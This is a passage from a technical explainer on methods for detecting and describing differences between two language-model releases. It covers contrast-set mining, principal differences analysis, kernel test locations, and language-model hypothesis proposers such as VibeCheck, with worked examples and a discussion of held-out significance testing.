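Only the last row passes. STUCCO would have missed it if it had pruned the "refusal" branch because the overall gap was 0.1 points. The conjunction is also surprising, because a log-linear model fitted to the pairs predicts about 28 refusals of Spanish medical questions from the new release, but there were 40.

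The analyst now freezes the rules for labelling topics, languages and refusals, along with the hypothesis that the new release refuses medical prompts in Spanish more often than the old one does. The held-out set contains 96 such prompts. Both releases refuse 6 of them, neither refuses 62, the new release alone refuses 25, and the old one alone refuses 3. A one-sided version of McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.000014. Unlike the chi-square test in the search, this test takes into account that both releases answered the same prompts.

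The refusal rate on these prompts rises from 9% to 32%, a difference of 23 points, give or take about 10. The difference was 32 points in the exploration set, and some shrinkage is normal after a search.

The choice of δ matters here because Spanish medical prompts make up only 5% of the exploration set, so a change on them alone can't move support by more than 5 points. With δ at 2 points, STUCCO would have missed the rise from 8% to 40%, and with δ above 5 points it would have missed even a change from never refusing to always refusing.

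### Other ways to rank the same conjunctions

Whether a difference confined to a few prompts looks important depends on the measure. Two neighbouring fields search the same hypothesis space as contrast-set mining but rank its members differently. Emerging patterns are conjunctions whose support rises sharply from one dataset to another, and their measure is the growth rate, the ratio of the two supports. In the invented example the growth rate is 5, while the support difference is only 1.6 points. Subgroup discovery looks for parts of a population that are both large and unusual in some property. Here that property would be which release wrote the response. A common measure is weighted relative accuracy,

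WRAcc(c) = P(c) × [P(G₁ | c) − P(G₁)].

The first factor rewards size and the second rewards unusualness.

Kralj Novak and colleagues prove that these measures translate into one another. Write s₁ and s₂ for the support of c in the two groups. Then P(c) P(G₁ | c) equals P(G₁) s₁, and P(c) equals P(G₁) s₁ + P(G₂) s₂. Substituting both into the formula gives

WRAcc(c) = P(G₁) × P(G₂) × (s₁ − s₂).

Weighted relative accuracy is the support difference multiplied by each release's share of the responses. These shares are the same for every conjunction, so the two measures rank conjunctions identically. If both releases contribute equally many responses, weighted relative accuracy is a quarter of the support difference. The growth rate also has a counterpart in subgroup discovery, the generalisation quotient p / (n + g), where p and n are the numbers of matching records in the two groups and g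 is a constant the analyst chooses. When g is zero, the quotient ranks conjunctions exactly as the growth rate does. A larger g favours conjunctions that match more records.

The survey compares two patterns. The first has 10% support in one group and 1% in the other, and the second has 70% and 10%. With 1,000 records in each group, the measures are as follows.

| Measure | 10% against 1% | 70% against 10% |
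|---|---|---|
| Support difference | 9 points | 60 points |
| Weighted relative accuracy | 0.0225 | 0.15 |
| Growth rate | 10 | 7 |
| Generalisation quotient, g = 10 | 5.0 | 6.4 |

Only the growth rate ranks the rarer pattern higher. This makes it useful for finding changes in rare behaviour, but it can easily mislead, because a phrase that occurs in three responses from one release and none from the other has an infinite growth rate. Kralj Novak and colleagues note that contrast-set researchers paid the most attention to false discoveries from multiple testing, while the other two methods did not correct for them by default.

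### Later algorithms

Later work changed both the tests and the search. STUCCO's chi-square test can show that several groups differ without showing which ones. In Azevedo's example, it reports a difference in working hours among people with bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees. His method uses one-sided tests on pairs of groups and finds a significant difference only between the bachelor's and doctoral groups. Two language models form only one pair, so his test adds only the direction of the difference.

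*A Tree-Based Contrast Set-Mining Approach to Detecting Group Differences* introduces DIFF, an algorithm that considers relative as well as absolute differences between groups. DIFF stores the search space in a compressed tree. In the paper's experiments, it found the complete set of significant differences more efficiently than STUCCO.

RuleKit-CS, presented in *Separate and conquer heuristic allows robust mining of contrast sets* (Gudyś, Sikora and Wróbel, 2022), replaces the exhaustive search with a greedy one. It builds one conjunction at a time, always adding the condition that most improves a quality score, then sets aside the records it has covered and starts again on the rest. It makes several passes and penalises attributes it has already used, so that it can find different descriptions of the same records. This approach could miss the refusals in the invented example, because neither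 "medical" nor "Spanish" shows much of a difference on its own.

### The limits of conjunctions

The number of conjunctions grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are about 3.5 billion, because a conjunction can require each attribute to be yes, require it to be no, or leave it out. Allowing at most three conditions reduces this to 9,920, but the search then can't find a change that depends on four conditions. Long conjunctions also match few prompts, so even an exhaustive search would have little power to confirm them.

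Many of the results are redundant. When Bay and Pazzani examined the errors of a decision tree on the census data, STUCCO returned 143 rules. The sample they print has separate entries for married men, husbands with high salaries, husbands who work long hours, husbands in craft and repair jobs, and husbands in management, all of which had passed the filter for surprise. A developer who finds five such rules about a new release may be looking at one change, so the number of rules is a poor guide to how much the release has changed.

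A stricter filter shortens the list of differences but can remove useful ones. Satsangi describes a comparison of a department store's sales on two days, in which STUCCO found 19 contrast sets and a more lenient program found 83 rules. The 83 rules covered all 19 contrast sets. Some of the extra rules were potentially useful to the store, and others were probably spurious.

The exact list also depends on the sample. Bay and Pazzani ran STUCCO on 20 random samples of 5,000 census records and measured the overlap between each pair of results as the number of rules in both lists divided by the number in either. The average overlap was between 40% and 54%, depending on the task. C5's overlap was lower, at 5% to 25%, but STUCCO could still produce a noticeably different list from a second sample.

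The most serious limit is that someone has to supply the attributes. An analyst who does not suspect that the language of the prompt matters may never record it. In the invented example, the nearest conjunction would then be "refusal and medical", which fails its test, so the change would go unnoticed. Later methods have a language model propose the attributes, which widens the choice but adds another source of error.

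STUCCO also accepts only categories, so numeric measurements have to be divided into ranges. For the census data, Bay and Pazzani looked at histograms and chose cut points that seemed meaningful to them. Response length would likewise have to become "short" or "long", which would hide a change that only made long responses longer.

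## How does principal differences analysis find differences?

Principal differences analysis (PDA) works directly with numerical measurements, whereas STUCCO requires the analyst to divide them into ranges first. Mueller and Jaakkola (2015), in *Principal Differences Analysis*, describe each observation by numerical features, then search for the weighted sum of those features on which two samples differ most. In a comparison of two releases of a language model, each observation would be a response, and its features could include word count, number of tables and a judge's score for formality. A sparse version sets most of the weights to zero, so the result includes only some of the features.

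### The distance between two sorted samples

PDA uses the squared Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one sample into the other. The work of moving a point is the square of the distance it travels. For a single feature, we can calculate this by sorting both samples, pairing the values by rank, and averaging the squared gaps. Suppose each release writes five responses, with these lengths in hundreds of words.

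| Rank | Old release | New release | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 16 |

The squared gaps add up to 17, so the distance is 17/5 = 3.4. No other pairing gives a smaller total. For example, pairing the old 5 with the new 5 and the old 4 with the new 9 would raise the total to 25. Splitting the lengths at 250 words would have hidden the change, since each release has three responses above that length.

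Some tests average the gaps without squaring them, as *Refereeing the Referees* (2024) does in its comparison of tests for scientific simulators. Averaged this way, the distance would be 1 here. Squaring gives more weight to a few large changes.

When the samples have different sizes, quantiles replace ranks. Let F⁻¹(p) be the value below which a share p of the first sample falls, and G⁻¹(p) the same for the second. The distance is then

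D = ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(p) − G⁻¹(p))² dp.

For a yes-or-no feature coded as 1 or 0, D is the difference in rates. If tables appear in 10% of one release's responses and 16% of the other's, D is 0.06, the same as STUCCO's support difference.

### The objective

A direction β is a list of weights, one for each feature. It gives a response with features x the score βᵀx = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, which statisticians call a projection. PDA solves

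max over β of D(βᵀX, βᵀY), subject to ‖β‖₂ ≤ 1 and β₁ ≥ 0.

The first condition limits the sum of the squared weights to 1, because otherwise doubling every weight would quadruple the distance. The second condition removes duplicate solutions, since β and −β give the same distance. The sparse version, SPARDA, adds a third condition that at most k weights are nonzero.

The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies reducing many features to one score. Two distributions that agree on every projection are equal, so if the joint distribution of the features differs between releases, its projection onto some direction differs too. Suppose half of each release's responses contain headings and half contain tables, independently in the old release but always together in the new one. Each feature is as common as before, but their sum equals 1 in half of the old responses and in none of the new ones. With equal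 weights of 1/√2, D is 0.25.

The theorem applies to the features, not the text, so PDA, like STUCCO, can't find a change that no feature records. Requiring sparse directions means PDA can miss other changes too. For example, if three features are related only through whether an even number of them is present, no direction with two non-zero weights will reveal a change in that relationship.

### How the algorithm finds a direction

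For a fixed pairing of the responses, finding the best direction is a standard eigenvector problem. But changing the direction changes the order of the scores, and therefore the pairing. The objective can have several local maxima, and an algorithm that only accepts improvements may stop at a poor one.

Mueller and Jaakkola first solve an easier problem. Let M_ij be the share of weight that pairs response xᵢ with response yⱼ. Then

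D(βᵀX, βᵀY) = min over M of βᵀ W_M β, where W_M = Σ M_ij (xᵢ − yⱼ)(xᵢ − yⱼ)ᵀ.

They replace β with the matrix B = ββᵀ, which turns βᵀ W_M β into tr(W_M B), a linear function of B. The minimum of several linear functions is concave, so it has no false peaks. The remaining obstacle is that B must have rank one to correspond to a single direction. Dropping that requirement gives a semidefinite relaxation:

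max over B of { min over M of tr(W_M B) − λ Σ |B_rs| },

where B is positive semidefinite with trace 1. The penalty λ pushes entries of B towards zero, and so controls how many features survive. The algorithm takes the leading eigenvector of the solution as its first estimate of β.

The second stage, tightening, returns to the original objective. It sorts the scores, pairs them, adjusts the weights to increase the distance for that pairing, sets all but the k largest weights to zero, and repeats. Tightening alone can do poorly. In an example with three features, tightening from a random start ended at a much worse direction than the relaxation found. The relaxation is slower, though. Each of its steps takes time proportional to d³n² for d features and n responses per release, compared with dn log n for a tightening step, so doubling the number of features makes a relaxation step take about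 eight times as long.

### Equal means and different spreads

Three older or related methods also look for informative directions, but they maximise different quantities. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which one dataset varies most. Linear discriminant analysis finds the direction with the largest gap between two means, relative to the spread within each group. Contrastive PCA, which Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, introduced, looks for directions with high variance in a target dataset and low variance in a background dataset. It maximises

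vᵀ C_X v − α vᵀ C_Y v,

where C_X and C_Y are the covariance matrices of the target and the background, and α sets the penalty for background variance.

Suppose an analyst scores responses for length and formality, and both scores average zero in both releases. The variance of length is 9 in both releases, while the variance of formality rises from 1 in the old release to 4 in the new one, whose responses are sometimes very formal and sometimes very casual. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the methods give the following results.

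| Method | Value for length | Value for formality | Direction chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on the new release | 9 | 4 | length |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0 | 0 | none |
| Contrastive PCA, new release as target, α = 1 | 0 | 3 | formality |
| Contrastive PCA, old release as target, α = 1 | 0 | −3 | length |
| PDA | 0 | 1 | formality |

For two normal distributions with equal means, D is the squared difference between their standard deviations, which gives (2 − 1)² = 1 in the last row.

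Contrastive PCA finds the change only if the analyst picks the right target and a suitable α. With the new release as target, it would select length for any α below 0.625. Abid and colleagues' program tries 40 values of α between 0.1 and 1,000 and shows a few representative results. Contrastive PCA also uses only variances and covariances, so unlike PDA, it would miss formality scores that split into two clusters while keeping the same variance.

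Contrastive PCA is instead designed to reveal structure within the target data. Abid and colleagues applied it to measurements of 77 proteins from 270 mice that had received shock therapy, with 135 untreated mice as the background. It largely separated the mice with Down syndrome from the others, which ordinary PCA did not.

### Convergence and significance

Mueller and Jaakkola prove their convergence results for samples of equal size n, with continuous features confined to a ball of radius R. If some direction has a true distance of at least Δ, the largest distance in the sample exceeds Δ − ε with probability greater than

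1 − 4 exp(−nε² / 16R⁴).

This guarantee is conservative. With R = 1, the distance can be as large as 4, and guaranteeing an ε of 0.1 with 95% probability requires about 7,000 responses from each release.

If the two distributions are identical, the largest distance stays below ε with probability greater than

1 − C₁ (1 + R²/ε)ᵈ exp(−C₂nε² / R⁴),

where C₁ and C₂ are unspecified constants. The exponent d reflects the number of features searched. To keep the same guarantee, the number of responses must grow roughly in proportion to the number of features.

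Another theorem gives conditions for identifying which features differ. Suppose k features differ strongly enough between the samples and the rest have the same joint distribution in both. Then the best direction with k non-zero weights puts them on exactly the k features that differ, with probability approaching one as the samples grow. In practice, the analyst does not know k, the algorithm may not find the best direction, and yes-or-no features violate the theorem's assumption of continuity.

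Mueller and Jaakkola assess significance by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search, as described earlier. In their simulations, they used 100 shuffles and chose λ again for each one, taking the value whose direction gave the largest distance on held-out data.

### Results on artificial data and gene expression

MADELON is an artificial dataset from a 2003 feature-selection competition. It has two classes of 1,000 points each, and 20 of its 500 features are relevant. Five of these separate the classes only in combination, and the other 15 are noisy mixtures of the five. At many settings of λ, SPARDA found 14 relevant features and no irrelevant ones. The competition's winning entry selected only 8 of the 20, but it was designed to classify the points, not to describe every difference. When SPARDA chose λ automatically, it selected 17 relevant features and 29 irrelevant ones. A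 significant result for the whole direction would not show that each selected feature is relevant.

*Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison* (Mitsuzawa, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) identifies the choice of λ as a common weakness of such methods. These methods miss real differences when the penalty is too strong and admit false ones when it is too weak. The paper recommends a setting with high estimated power and a low permutation p-value for the selected features.

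Mueller and Jaakkola also measured power on simulated data with 100 points per sample and between 3 and 60 features. All the means were zero, and the two samples differed only in the variances and covariances of the first three features. With three features, SPARDA matched methods that use all the features. As irrelevant features were added, it kept high power and did better than PDA without sparsity, a kernel test, the Wasserstein distance on all features, and an earlier projection method called DiProPerm. The simulation suited SPARDA because only a few features differed.

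A test of SPARDA on real data compared 1,691 cells from the somatosensory cortex of young mice with 1,314 from the hippocampus, using the expression of 10,305 genes. LIMMA, a standard method that tests each gene for a difference in means, was also run on the data. Three of SPARDA's ten highest-weighted genes were also among LIMMA's ten largest differences. But *Snca*, a gene linked to Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, ranked 11th in SPARDA and 349th by LIMMA's p-values. Many cells had moved from low to high expression of *Snca* without the whole distribution shifting, a change that the Wasserstein distance captures well.

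A second analysis used the 500 genes with the highest average expression, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 within each group of cells. This removed differences in mean and variance between the groups, and focused the search on genes whose relationships with other genes had changed. Most of the ten highest-weighted genes had known roles in signalling and regulation.

These results are suggestive, but the correct answer is unknown, and agreement with earlier biological findings is weaker evidence than a test on new cells. The direction in the first analysis was also not very sparse. Its largest weight was 0.0593, and the squared weights must add up to 1, so at least 285 genes had non-zero weights. A person can read the top ten genes, but they account for only about 3% of the total squared weight.

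### Test locations instead of directions

The Cramér–Wold theorem guarantees that some direction shows a difference, but that difference may be too small to detect. Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016) make this objection to PDA in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*, and look for points instead of directions. Their method places a few test locations among the data where one sample has more observations nearby than the other. They take the underlying test from *Fast Two-Sample Testing with Analytic Representations of Probability Measures* (2015) and optimise the locations.

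The closeness of an observation x to a location v is

k(x, v) = exp(−‖x − v‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 at the location and falls towards 0 further away. For J locations, the i-th pair of observations gives a list of J differences,

zᵢ = (k(xᵢ, v₁) − k(yᵢ, v₁), …, k(xᵢ, v_J) − k(yᵢ, v_J)).

If z̄ is the average of these lists and S their covariance matrix, the statistic is

λₙ = n z̄ᵀ (S + γI)⁻¹ z̄.

The small constant γ keeps the matrix inverse stable. For large samples from identical distributions, λₙ follows a chi-square distribution with J degrees of freedom, so the test needs no shuffling. With one location and a negligible γ, the statistic is n z̄²/s², where z̄ is the average of the differences and s is their standard deviation. For two releases that answer 200 held-out prompts with z̄ = 0.03 and s = 0.2, λₙ is 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.034. Because the formula uses only the difference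 within each pair, both responses in a pair can come from the same prompt.

The method chooses the locations and σ by maximising λₙ on one half of the data, then keeps them fixed and runs the test on the other half. The sign of z̄ at a location shows which sample is more common there.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tried this on papers from the machine-learning conference NIPS between 1988 and 2015. They assigned papers to four fields by keywords in the titles and described each paper by its use of 2,000 randomly chosen nouns, reduced to their stems. They used one location and a p-value cut-off of 0.01, and repeated each comparison 500 times with different random splits. To interpret the result, they recorded the words with the five largest coordinates in each learned location and ranked them by how often they were recorded.

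| Fields compared | Rejections, optimised location | Rejections, random location | Highest-ranked word stems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference, split at random | 1.2% | 1.8% | collabor, traffic, bay, permut, net |
| Bayesian inference and deep learning | 95.4% | 3.4% | infer, bay, mont, adaptor, motif |
| Bayesian inference and neuroscience | 100% | 30.0% | spike, markov, cortex, dropout, recurr |
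| Learning theory and neuroscience | 96.0% | 57.2% | polici, interconnect, hardwar, decay, histolog |

The optimised location greatly increased power, and the false-positive rate in the first row stayed close to 1%. The evidence that the locations are readable is mixed. "Spike", "markov" and "cortex" are good answers because the researchers had used those words to define the fields. But the words for learning theory and neuroscience barely describe either field, although the test detected a difference 96% of the time. The first row also has a list of words, though there was no difference to describe.

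### More general tests are often harder to read

Later researchers call the distance along the maximising direction the max-sliced Wasserstein distance. *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance* (2020) extends the idea to several directions at once. Another approach averages the distance over many directions, and *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) proves that a permutation test based on this average is valid at any sample size. However, the average does not identify a particular direction for a person to interpret.

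*Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (Hu and Lin, 2026) uses half of the data to learn several directions and a neural network that separates the projected samples, then tests the result on the other half. The method needs no shuffling and can limit the directions to a few features. An analyst could then see which features matter, but could not tell from the neural network how they differ.

### What makes a direction readable

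None of Mueller and Jaakkola's experiments used text, so applying PDA to language models first requires choosing features. One option is an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text so that similar texts lie close together. PDA can find a direction in an embedding, but a reader can't interpret "0.7 times coordinate 12 minus 0.7 times coordinate 305". Making the direction sparse does not help, because a single coordinate need not correspond to any concept. Rotating the whole embedding would change every coordinate without changing the distances between texts. An analyst could read the responses with the highest and lowest scores and describe what they share, but that description would be a new hypothesis and would need its own held-out test.

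A sparse direction over named features is easy to interpret. For example, "0.8 times headings plus 0.6 times tables" describes a score for visual structure that a person can compute for any response. The features can be counts, a judge's ratings or labelled SAE features. Near-duplicate features can make the weights unstable. For example, the number of words and the number of sentences carry almost the same information, so a small change in the data can shift the weight from one to the other.

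The distances also depend on the features' units, so if one feature is length in words and another is the number of tables, length will dominate. The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation across the pooled responses, but this gives more weight to rare features. Before rescaling, a phrase that rises from 0% to 2% of responses has a distance of 0.02, and one that rises from 40% to 60% has a distance of 0.2. After rescaling, the distances are about 2.0 and 0.8, so the rare phrase ranks first.

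### Testing a frozen direction

Wang, Dey and Xie (2023), in *Variable Selection for Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, select a few features on training data, then run a permutation test on the remaining data with that selection fixed. The same design works for a PDA direction:

1. Use the exploration set to find β. Freeze the rules for measuring each feature, the constants used for rescaling, the weights and the number of held-out prompts.
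2. Compute the score βᵀx for every held-out response, and then the distance D between the two releases' scores.
3. Swap the labels "old" and "new" at random within each prompt and recompute D, keeping β fixed. The formula given by Modarressi and colleagues then turns the results into a p-value.

Each shuffle only requires sorting the scores again, so this is much faster than repeating the search. But D doesn't show whether the new release scores higher, lower or more variably, so the analyst should also freeze a plain statement of the difference. In the formality example, the statement could be that the new release more often scores more than 2 points away from the exploration set's average. The expected rates are about 5% for the old release and 32% for the new one. Each response either meets this condition or doesn't, so McNemar's test can check the statement on the held-out responses.

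A claim that headings and tables have both become more common needs a separate test for each, with a correction for testing two hypotheses. Separate tests would miss the difference in the earlier example, where headings and tables kept the same rates but began to occur together. Mitsuzawa and colleagues count both features as part of the difference in such a case, and the hypothesis to freeze is that headings and tables appear together in the same response more often.

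## How can a language model propose differences in plain words?

STUCCO and PDA can search only features that somebody has chosen in advance, whereas a language model can write the candidate differences itself. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, had one model read a few texts from each of two collections and write sentences about how the collections differ. A second model then checked each sentence on many more texts. The collections can contain any kind of text, including responses from two releases of a language model.

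### A sentence as a guess about the source

Call the collections D₀ and D₁. A sentence s, such as "is more formal", defines a comparison between two texts:

h_s(x₁, x₀) = 1 if people consider x₁ more s than x₀, and 0 otherwise.

In practice "people" means the majority vote of several crowdworkers. The quality of the sentence is its classification accuracy,

CA(h_s) = E[h_s(x₁, x₀)],

where x₁ is a random text from D₁ and x₀ a random text from D₀. Suppose someone draws one text from each collection and guesses that the more formal one came from D₁. CA is how often that guess is right, and a sentence that doesn't separate the collections scores about 0.5. If a numerical score decides which text is more formal, CA is the same as the AUC.

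The hypothesis space is every sentence that makes sense as a comparison. No program can search that space the way STUCCO searches its tree, and paying people to compare thousands of pairs for each sentence would cost too much. The method therefore uses language models both to propose the sentences and to compare the pairs.

### The proposer and the judge

The proposer, GPT-3, could take in little text, so its prompt held only five examples from each collection. The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence for GPT-3 to complete, "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". A typical completion was "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, and the second describes a whole group, so nobody could check it on a single text. To prevent this, the researchers blocked words such as "group" and cut each completion at the first comma or full stop.

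Five random texts may show no difference between the collections, because the collections usually overlap. The researchers therefore first trained a classifier to tell the collections apart, then picked examples that it classified with high confidence. They gave the proposer ten random sets from the most distinctive 5% of texts, ten from the top 20% and ten from the full range. It generated two sentences for each set, 60 in all.

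These examples exaggerate the difference, so the judge (the paper's "verifier") scored each sentence on 400 random pairs. The judge was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. It received two texts, A and B, and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" Let V(s, x₁, x₀) be 1 if it answered yes with x₁ as text A, and 0 if it answered no. The score for a pair is

½ [V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1].

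A pair scores 1 if the judge answers yes only when x₁ comes first, 0 if it answers yes only when x₀ comes first, and 0.5 if it gives the same answer in both orders, so a tendency to answer yes does not raise the score. The average over the 400 pairs estimates CA, and the method reports the five sentences with the highest averages.

Neither model had been trained for this work, so the researchers made training data. They collected 302 sentences, such as "loves school" and "is written in first person", had GPT-3 write texts to fit each one, and paid crowdworkers to reject the texts that didn't fit. They then trained GPT-3 to recover the sentence from five texts that fitted it and five that didn't, and trained the judge to pick which of two texts fitted a sentence better.

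### Accuracy against human descriptions

The researchers tested the method on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described what set one class apart, such as "is about sports". They rated how similar each of the five reported sentences was to the human description, without knowing which version of the system had written it. The table gives the share of datasets on which at least one of the five sentences had the same or nearly the same meaning as the human description.

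| Version | Close match |
|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, untrained, no judge | 7% |
| Smaller GPT-3, untrained, with judge | 31% |
| Smaller GPT-3, trained, with judge | 61% |
| Largest GPT-3, trained, with judge | 76% |

A control that could only choose among the 302 training sentences scored 19%, so the trained proposer had not simply memorised them. The best version falls from 76% to 59% if only its top-ranked sentence counts. In one odd failure, on questions that ask about an entity, the closest of its five sentences was "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'".

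The human descriptions were not always right either. One dataset was described as separating subjective from objective sentences, and several research groups had used it to test whether models recognise subjectivity. The system described the objective class as film plot summaries and the subjective class as film reviews. The raters marked both descriptions as unrelated to the human ones, but the sentences did come from plot summaries and reviews, so the system's descriptions were more accurate.

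In another case, the system reported that spam messages in a popular dataset contained more hyperlinks. The researchers followed this up by giving a classifier trained on that dataset ten of their own research messages, all with links. It marked all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links.

These models are several generations old, and the percentages date from 2022. A more important problem today is that the paper describes no held-out set or significance test for the reported sentences. Taking the best of 60 sentences inflates the score. If all 60 were no better than chance, averaging 50% accuracy on 400 independent pairs, the best would typically score about 0.56.

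### Adding the user's goal

A difference can be true but useless, such as "achieves higher scores" when an analyst compares high-scoring essays with low-scoring ones to learn about writing style. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the proposer a statement of what the user wanted to know. They also assembled 675 pairs of text collections from business, social science, the humanities, health and machine learning, including some pairs of outputs from two language models. They split each collection into one half for exploration and one for validation.

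The new system scores a sentence on one text at a time. Let T(h, x) be the certainty, from 0 to 1, that hypothesis h is true of text x, averaged over three crowdworkers. The validity of h is

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over collection A − average of T(h, x) over collection B.

For a plain yes-or-no property this is STUCCO's support difference. The steps use the two halves as follows.

1. **Propose, on the exploration half.** The proposer, a later version of GPT-3, reads the goal and up to 25 distinctive texts from each collection. The sets are balanced so that no single word is much more common on one side, which discourages sentences about mere vocabulary. New sets follow until there are 60 hypotheses.
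2. **Rewrite, with no data.** GPT-3 removes comparisons, so that "is more likely to include slang" becomes "includes slang", which a judge can check on one text.
3. **Score, on the exploration half.** The judge is Flan-T5, an open language model trained further on crowdworkers' ratings of 3,138 pairs of a hypothesis and a text. The researchers arranged the training so that the judge never worked on a problem whose ratings it had learned from. The difference between its average scores for the two collections, V′, stands in for V.
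4. **Filter, on the exploration half.** A t-test compares those averages, and the system reports every hypothesis with a p-value of 0.001 or less. It then repeats the process for hypotheses about collection B.
5. **Confirm, on the validation half.** Crowdworkers rate fresh texts for a small selection of the reported hypotheses.

The p-values in step 4 come from the same half that shaped the hypotheses, so the t-test includes some texts that the proposer had read and that were chosen for being distinctive. The guarantee for frozen hypotheses therefore does not apply. The distortion should be larger when the proposer has read a larger share of the collection. Even with perfect p-values, some findings would be due to chance. With 60 hypotheses in each direction on 675 problems, a threshold of 0.001 would admit up to about 81 false ones, compared with the 3,296 that the system reported.

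A tiny p-value in step 4 also applies only to the judge's answers. In a comparison of Obama's speeches with Trump's, the description "Argues for a path forward to promote the fair and just treatment of immigrants" had a p-value of about 10⁻⁷³. Chance can't explain why Flan-T5 output "yes" more often for Obama's speeches, but people might disagree with those outputs.

Step 5 is a proper held-out test. It cost about $1,500, so the researchers applied it to only 21 hypotheses, which they picked by hand as relevant, easy for a layperson to judge and likely to pass with fewer than 200 texts. Picking hypotheses that were likely to pass is legitimate here because the choice did not use the validation half. They kept 13, citing the Benjamini–Hochberg method with an FDR of 10%. By the usual rule, the cut-off at rank 13 of 21 is 0.062, and the 13th p-value was 0.070, so only 12 should have passed.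 The extra hypothesis was that headlines from 2010 mentioned disasters and crimes more often than those from 2014. The FDR guarantee covers only the 21 hypotheses that crowdworkers checked, not the other 3,275.

Every effect shrank, and the average across the 13 hypotheses fell from 0.29 (V′) to 0.12 (V). For "mentions lack of legroom", in reviews of a budget airline, the effect fell from 0.38 to 0.16. Both the texts and the judge changed between the two measurements, so we can't tell how much of the shrinkage is due to the search and how much to Flan-T5. The ranking held up better, with a correlation of 0.71 between V′ and V.

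### How much the goal and the judge help

Zhong and colleagues built 300 artificial problems with known answers to measure accuracy. In each, two small collections differed completely in one respect, such as language, and partly in another, such as topic. The stated goal was to find the second difference, so a system that ignored the goal would tend to report the first, more obvious one and be wrong. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the share of correct answers was as follows.

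| | With the goal | Without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the best hypothesis | 27% | 15% |
| Random hypothesis, no judge | 8% | 5% |

The judge improved the results more than the goal did. The scoring was strict, and the best figure rose to 53% when answers similar to the correct one also counted.

On the realistic problems, three of the researchers rated 400 hypotheses for relevance without knowing whether the proposer had been given the goal. They rated 79% of the hypotheses fully relevant when the proposer had the goal and 52% when it didn't, with average scores of 1.68 and 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 2. Crowdworkers' ratings differed much less, averaging 1.56 with the goal and 1.44 without it.

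Some hypotheses passed for the wrong reason. In a comparison of reviews of two airlines, the proposer wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Taken literally, this can only be true of reviews of American Airlines, even if both airlines' staff are equally rude. The same could happen in a comparison of two chatbots if a hypothesis names one of them.

### VibeCheck

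Unlike the two systems above, *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares two language models' responses to the same prompt side by side. Its candidate differences, called vibes, are axes with a low and a high end, such as "formal → friendly".

GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both responses, usually five prompts at a time, and lists the axes on which the responses differ. The program merges similar axes and keeps up to ten. Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then judge which response is higher on each axis. Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and its verdict counts as a tie if it changes with the order. The two judges' verdicts are combined into a score of 1, 0 or −1.

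The program keeps an axis only if the judges agree on it enough and it separates the two models. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and must be at least 0.2, a lenient limit. Separability is the average score over all prompts and must be at least 0.05. The program then fits a regression that uses the remaining axes to predict which model wrote which response. It gives GPT-4o the pairs that the regression got wrong and prompts it to propose new axes that would explain them. Most experiments used three such rounds.

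A second regression uses the axes to predict which response the user preferred. Both regressions are tested on held-out prompts. The main experiment used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, and compared Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. It used 839 prompts for the search and held out another 839.

| Axes | Identifies the model | Predicts the preferred response |
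|---|---|---|
| Ten generic axes written in advance | 72% | 61% |
| VibeCheck, one round | 69% | 60% |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | 80% | 61% |

Searching the responses helped tell the models apart, but only after repeated rounds. It was no better than generic axes such as humour and formality for predicting what users like.

According to the axes, Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and examples, and made fewer remarks on ethics. "I", "we" and "you" appeared three times as often in its responses. Users tended to prefer most of these traits, which may help explain why Llama matched the other two models on Chatbot Arena despite lower benchmark scores.

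To check the search itself, Dunlap and colleagues compared answers by GPT-3.5 with answers by people, a contrast 200 human annotators had already studied. VibeCheck found most of what the annotators had found, but missed that GPT-3.5 invents facts and sticks more literally to the question. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o overlooked these traits because they are weaknesses of GPT models in general.

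The accuracy of preference predictions should be compared with that of always choosing the model preferred more often. On mathematics problems that both models had solved, five axes distinguished GPT-4o from Llama-405b 97% of the time and predicted the preferred response 73% of the time. But the preference labels, which came from language models in this case, favoured GPT-4o on 76% of the problems, so always choosing GPT-4o would have done at least as well. The same problem affects a comparison of news summaries, where the axes predicted preferences 61% of the time and one model won 71% of the contests.

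The VibeCheck paper acknowledges that running the method again can produce different axes. Kempf and colleagues later used a similar method that extracts differences one prompt at a time and then clusters them, so each hypothesis summarises a pattern that recurs across prompts.

### Testing a whole description

Other methods produce a longer description and test it as a whole. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to summarise how one model performs on one topic, such as high-school physics, in a card of about ten short entries. Claude drafts the card from a small batch of questions and answers, then merges in findings from each further batch, because summarising everything in one pass gave vague results.

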